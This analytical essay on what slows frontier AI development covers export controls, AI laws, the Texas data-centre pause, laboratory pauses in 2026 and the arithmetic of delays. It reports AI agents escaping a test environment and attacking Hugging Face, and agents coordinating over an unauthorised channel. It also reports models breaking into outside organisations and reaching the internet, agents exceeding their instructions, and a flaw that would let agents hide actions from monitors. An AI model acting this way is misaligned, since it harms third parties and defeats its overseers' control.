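One can translate a loss of chips into a delay. If a country loses a share s of its computing power, and its computing power normally grows g-fold a year, the loss sets it back by

ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

years. Suppose that China's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's. Without the smuggled third, it would have been about five months behind where it was. If the November rule ended all remote access and Chinese companies found no replacement, they would lose less than four months of growth. Even a perfectly enforced rule would therefore buy the United States only a short delay, unless it also lowered the rate at which China's capacity grows afterwards.

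The rate may matter more, and the controls seem to work better there. They cover the machines and memory that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, needs to expand. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and projects about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

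### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese laboratories say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than one in five. Companies like to blame a shortage for their shortcomings, but these admissions are more believable because they also reveal weakness to customers.

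China is further behind the United States in AI computing power than in AI capability. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so if China's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take just over two years to reach the current American level.

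One interpretation is that the controls slowed China, and that the gap would be smaller or absent without them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who testified in June 2026, points out that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that this could reach 17 times by 2027. Another interpretation is that Chinese laboratories learned to do more with less because of scarcity. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that China concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines partly because its computing power and capital are limited, and partly because of Beijing's own priorities.

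DeepSeek's V3 model supports the view that political choices shape AI development. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the 2022 US export rules. The H800s calculated as fast as H100s but exchanged data much more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and arranged the work so that calculation rarely had to wait for data. They would have had much less reason to do this with unrestricted chips.

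Efficiency doesn't make up for a shortage of chips, because competitors can use the same methods. DeepSeek published its methods, and an American laboratory can apply them to ten times as many chips. A small gap between Chinese and American models also doesn't show that scarcity caused the efficiency, since Chinese laboratories learned from American papers, products and, in some cases, probably the models' own answers. American laboratories look for savings too, because all AI laboratories want more computation than they have.

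US export controls on chips probably gave Chinese laboratories a reason to economise on computation and still left them with weaker models than they would have built with cheap computation. How much weaker is hard to estimate because OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight weeks after the first controls of October 2022. Chinese companies and investors rushed into language models just as chips became scarce, so comparing the years before and after the controls can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the new investment.

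The controls have done little to change when a capability first appears anywhere, since American laboratories usually develop it first. They affect when China gets it and what kind of AI Chinese companies build. Some members of Congress want tighter controls. On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked for four export-control bills, including one on remote access, to be added to the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*.

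### Laws on AI

The AI laws that Europe and California have passed affect the pace of development much less. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those who train one with more than 10^25 operations must also assess its serious risks and report incidents. Developers don't need permission to train a model, and the Act doesn't limit its size.

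California's frontier AI law of 2025 is similar. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. The five biggest investors spend that much on property and equipment about every 35 seconds, according to figures from PYMNTS. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made it easier to sue them for disasters.

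There is little evidence that either law has delayed a frontier model, and no good estimate of how long any delay lasted. Finishing the required documentation could delay a release by some weeks, but outsiders see only the release date, and firms have many other reasons to be late.

European rules have had a clearer effect on availability. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Italy's regulator made ChatGPT unavailable there for four weeks that spring. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. Both cases concerned privacy law and predated the AI Act, and they delayed access to the models but not their development.

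### The Texas pause

Governments can control computation more directly through electricity, because data centres can't run without it. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reported that on 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first joint study of large new users and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to hold back its permits as well.

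The queue of projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid overstates how much will be built, because developers often file several requests for one project and many never build. More than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, had together requested over 474 gigawatts, while Texas's record peak demand is a little over 90. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and dropped 373 from the study. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres could face delays, while many others fell outside the order.

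The pause on permits lasted eight weeks. The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, and one went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. The pause on grid connections apparently continued, since National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

It is too early to measure how this affected the pace of AI, because a data centre that misses a connection in autumn 2026 would mostly have affected models in 2027 or later. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the formula for lost chips implies that a pause keeping 10% of the world's AI computing power out of use would set progress in computation back by about six weeks. A one-year setback would require keeping 60% out of use.

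Texas may go further. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers agree on stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Developers can build in another state or generate their own power, so a moratorium in Texas alone would mostly move the data centres. It would slow AI much more if other states with spare electricity did the same. Late deliveries suggest that the companies have little slack. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were behind schedule, as Fitzgerald notes.

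## What laboratories change when they pause or withhold a model

A laboratory can also choose to slow down even when it has all the chips and electricity it needs, and several did in 2026. The effect depends on what the laboratory stops doing, because training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it to customers are separate decisions.

### Training, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November 2026, covers the same three stages. The first is training, which produces the capability. The second is internal deployment, in which employees use the model for their work. They can connect it to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the statement. Customers get access only in the third stage, external deployment, or release.

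A decision not to train a model directly affects the pace of progress. So does a ban on internal use, if the model would have helped with research on its successors. A decision not to release a model mainly affects availability, but it can also affect the pace indirectly. It can slow progress because the laboratory loses revenue and its rivals have less to copy, or speed it up because chips that would have served customers can be used for research.

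Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows that a laboratory can withhold a model from the public while using it internally. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's staff said they worked much faster with a preview version. Even if they exaggerated, withholding the model from the public didn't stop them from using it to help build the next one.

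### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

OpenAI made the best-known early decision to withhold a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy in August, which they made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

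OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months. It had no obvious effect on the pace of development, since OpenAI went on to train GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, and described it in May 2020. The students who replicated GPT-2 had OpenAI's paper to work from, so their copy was not an independent discovery.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 raises the opposite question of whether releasing a model can speed up AI development. The chatbot was not a large technical advance. OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months and had finished training GPT-4 in August. Large investments in OpenAI also predated ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and was negotiating a much larger investment in October 2022.

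After OpenAI released ChatGPT, more companies spent money on AI. Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency and hurried out its own chatbot. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres nearly tripled, from $3.6 billion in the quarter ending January 2023 to $10.3 billion two quarters later. The increase was so sudden that the release probably sped up investment rather than merely coinciding with its rise.

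ChatGPT's release probably didn't speed up the AI race by many years, because another company would very likely have launched a popular chatbot within a year or two. Google already had a capable chatbot that it had not released. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI started one a few months later, but Anthropic's decision would have mattered if its rivals had also held back their models.

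### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

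| Laboratory | What it held back | Background | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments and external cyber tests | Its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| Meta | The launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not known |
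| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in safety tests | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | No end date by 30 November |

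OpenAI's August pause was fairly narrow. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, so that run was delayed for longer than the announced two weeks.

Press reports disagree about the cause of the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* connects it to agents exceeding their instructions on US government websites, which OpenAI disclosed a few hours before it announced the pause. OpenAI later said the cause was a model in training that had gained limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting an error in the settings of the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's account fits the dates better, because it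 counts the 11 days from 20 September.

This pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more. When it ended, OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (its own use of the models), according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So for 11 days, its best models could not improve through training or help its researchers in the usual way.

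Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 19 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem in that time or decided to accept it.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is unusual because no incident caused it. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (making it behave as its developers intend). Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic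 took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), so it had held back at all three stages.

### Whether anyone can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, as *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, or will see the run start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have anyway.

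The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, provides some independent evidence of the delay. Anthropic mentioned the delay there as a risk to investors, and a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties. Anthropic therefore probably did delay something, but the prospectus doesn't show how much progress the company lost.

OpenAI's September pause was also hard for the public to follow, because the company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. After the August pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

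### What the laboratories did with the time

OpenAI used the 11 days to rebuild its training environment without live internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of it. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they found several ways out, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. It has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, separately found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had repaired its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified the repairs.

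Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Moving the engineers may slow the company down more than the delay itself, because the delay ends in January and the engineers may not return to capabilities work.

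The pauses did not visibly change the capability trend. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, but it was actually 174. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the acceleration he saw at the company in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Pauses of a few weeks would not reverse such investment.

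But the index could hardly have shown the effect of the pauses. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point and a six-week delay to about 1.6 points, while individual models often score several points above or below the trend. Many of the models released in November had also finished most of their training before September. A delay to pretraining in the winter of 2026–27 would show up in 2027, if at all.

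### The arithmetic of a pause

The effect on the time horizon is easier to see. If the horizon doubles every T days and progress stops completely for d days, then on any later date the horizon is

2^(−d/T)

times what it would have been. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, two weeks give 2^(−14/122) = 0.92, so the horizon is about 8% shorter. The last column of the table shows what would be left of a 40-hour horizon, roughly that of the best models in November 2026.

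| Delay | Horizon shorter by | 40 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 37.6 hours |
| Two weeks | 8% | 36.9 hours |
| Six weeks | 21% | 31.5 hours |
| Four months | 50% | 20 hours |
| One year | 87.5% | 5 hours |
| Two years | 98% | 38 minutes |

The percentage gap stays the same from then on, although the gap in hours grows as the horizon lengthens. The same delay also matters more when progress is faster. A two-week delay shortens the horizon by about 4% if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by about 15% if it doubles every two months.

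These figures are upper limits for the pauses of 2026, because no laboratory stopped everything. Amodei acknowledges in a note that Anthropic's smaller experiments continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If half of the usual progress continued, a six-week pause would cause a three-week delay, and the horizon would be 11% shorter instead of 21%.

Anthropic also introduced a rule that works differently from a pause. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Safety and security work are exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and wants US law to require 60 to 90 days. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would have multiplied their speed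 by s, a wait of W days sets them back by

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. For a model that makes research 20% faster, 14 days cost a little over two days and 90 days cost 15. For one that makes research ten times as fast, 90 days cost 81. The rule therefore costs little while AI helps only slightly with research, and takes effect mainly if a laboratory approaches the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Its weak point is the exemption, since Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

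### When only one laboratory stops

The frontier is whatever the best laboratory can do, so one company's delay doesn't automatically delay the frontier. Suppose the leader is L days ahead of its nearest rival and stops for d days while the rival continues. The frontier is then delayed by

the smaller of d and L

because after L days the rival has caught up. If a laboratory in second place stops, the frontier isn't delayed at all. If all laboratories stop together, the delay is the full d days.

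In November 2026 Anthropic's lead on the capabilities index lasted ten days at most. By this rule, its six-week delay would hold the frontier back by no more than ten days. Google was not waiting, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that it is substantial for Anthropic, which could fall from first place to third, but because the companies are so close, the delay matters much less for the world.

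A summary from Fudan University reaches the usual conclusion that if one laboratory stops, it will fall behind without making the world safer. The formula is a little too pessimistic because it assumes that a rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Rivals that rely on imitating the leader slow down when it stops, so the delay can exceed L.

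The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions. If every American laboratory stopped for two years and China's did not, the frontier would be delayed by 6 to 12 months and then move to China. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. On his own figures, American companies can't gain that much time by themselves. China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because export controls widened the gap.

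### Compute overhang

Another objection to a pause applies even if every laboratory stops. Chip factories keep working during a pause, so when it ends, laboratories have more hardware than they have ever used to train a model and could make up much of the lost progress in one jump. This surplus of computing power is called a compute overhang. In "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that developing advanced AI sooner could be safer because less hardware would have accumulated and progress would be more gradual.

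The effect is small for short pauses. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks and 11% in six. A training run that would have taken 100 days in November could take 90 in January, so a laboratory that delayed it by 42 days would make up ten of them. Computing time lost while chips sit idle can't be recovered.

Laboratories can catch up more after a longer pause. Suppose all the laboratories stop research and training for two years but keep buying chips at the usual rate. By the earlier estimates, the largest training run would have grown about 20-fold in that time and algorithmic efficiency ninefold. When the pause ends, the laboratories can do a training run 20 times larger, but their algorithms are still two years old. They recover about 58% of the lost growth in effective compute as soon as they finish the first large run. The two-year pause therefore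 delays progress by roughly ten months plus the length of that run.

The calculation assumes that investors would keep paying for chips that nobody could use for training. Some investors would, because the chips can also run existing models for customers. But the big technology companies now need lenders to help pay for data centres, and lenders expect better models to create demand for them. If budgets stopped growing, each dollar would still buy about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, but the laboratories would recover only about 10% of the lost growth. A two-year pause would then delay progress by more than 21 months.

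So the overhang depends on what a pause covers. An agreement that limited chip purchases or the size of training runs, as well as their start dates, would prevent most of the jump. Altman's conduct also weakens his argument. In early 2024, a year after he warned about accumulating hardware, he was looking for investors to expand the world's chip production enormously, which would have added to any future overhang. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had caught up in a jump after an interruption and found no clear example.

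The argument works better as a warning about restarting after a pause. If fourteen months' worth of progress arrived within a few months, people would have very little time to test each new model, even though the capability would still arrive later than without the pause.

### Attempts to slow down together

If one laboratory can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, those who want a longer delay need an agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Each company can stop its own work, but the signatories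 wanted all of them to slow down together, which no company can arrange alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei says he changed his mind about speed because of the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build AI. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world and studying them would have taught little.

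Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), presumably to show that companies can make such decisions themselves. President Trump rejected new restrictions and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

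Two weeks later Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal safety controls and outside auditors. The United States and China had also just announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI.

In November, Pachocki suggested more specifically that laboratories agree on a ceiling for capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure of capability is a model's average error in predicting text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, this error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones and isn't proposing that range as the ceiling. If these figures use natural logarithms,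 a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37% at 0.99, 40% at 0.91 and 50% at 0.68 to 0.70.

A ceiling has an advantage over a fixed-length pause because it lasts until the safety work is done. It also sets the leader back more, since rivals can use the time to catch up. A rule imposing a ceiling would be easy to evade, because laboratories test their models on different data and training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

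### What would bind anyone

None of these agreements forces a laboratory to slow down. The July statement is a petition. The White House accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and it concerns controls and audits more than speed. The channel with China lets the two governments tell each other about accidents, but neither has promised to train fewer models.

In the earlier example of two rivals, an agreement held if the chance of catching a cheat, multiplied by the penalty, was large enough. The evaluators could raise the chance of detection, but the accord leaves the penalty close to zero. A company that breaks a public promise can still lose customers, staff or political goodwill. In Amodei's experience, other companies become more interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

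Political pressure has produced some results. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, which it described as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. But the evaluators will see only what they need for each assessment, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. The agreements also give the evaluators no power to stop a training run.

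OpenAI has proposed something closer to such a power. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. At present OpenAI both writes this documentation and decides whether it is good enough.

Amodei now wants a federal law, because he thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies. Under it, regulators could forbid the release of a dangerous model, and companies would have to assess the risks both before training a model and before selling it. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei provides no check on the officials who would hold this power, and that big companies can afford to comply with rules that would shut out small ones. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the aims but suspects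 that an unwilling company could game the tests and risk reports without much difficulty.

Zvi also asks Amodei to explain what he means when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's argument about authoritarian states building AI first applies only if the United States pauses alone, since a pause that included China could not hand China the lead. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, concern whether a pause is desirable, not whether it is feasible.

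A court could act sooner than Congress. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its models. If the state wins, a judge might order OpenAI to change how it trains or tests its models. The order would not apply to OpenAI's rivals, which could continue as before.
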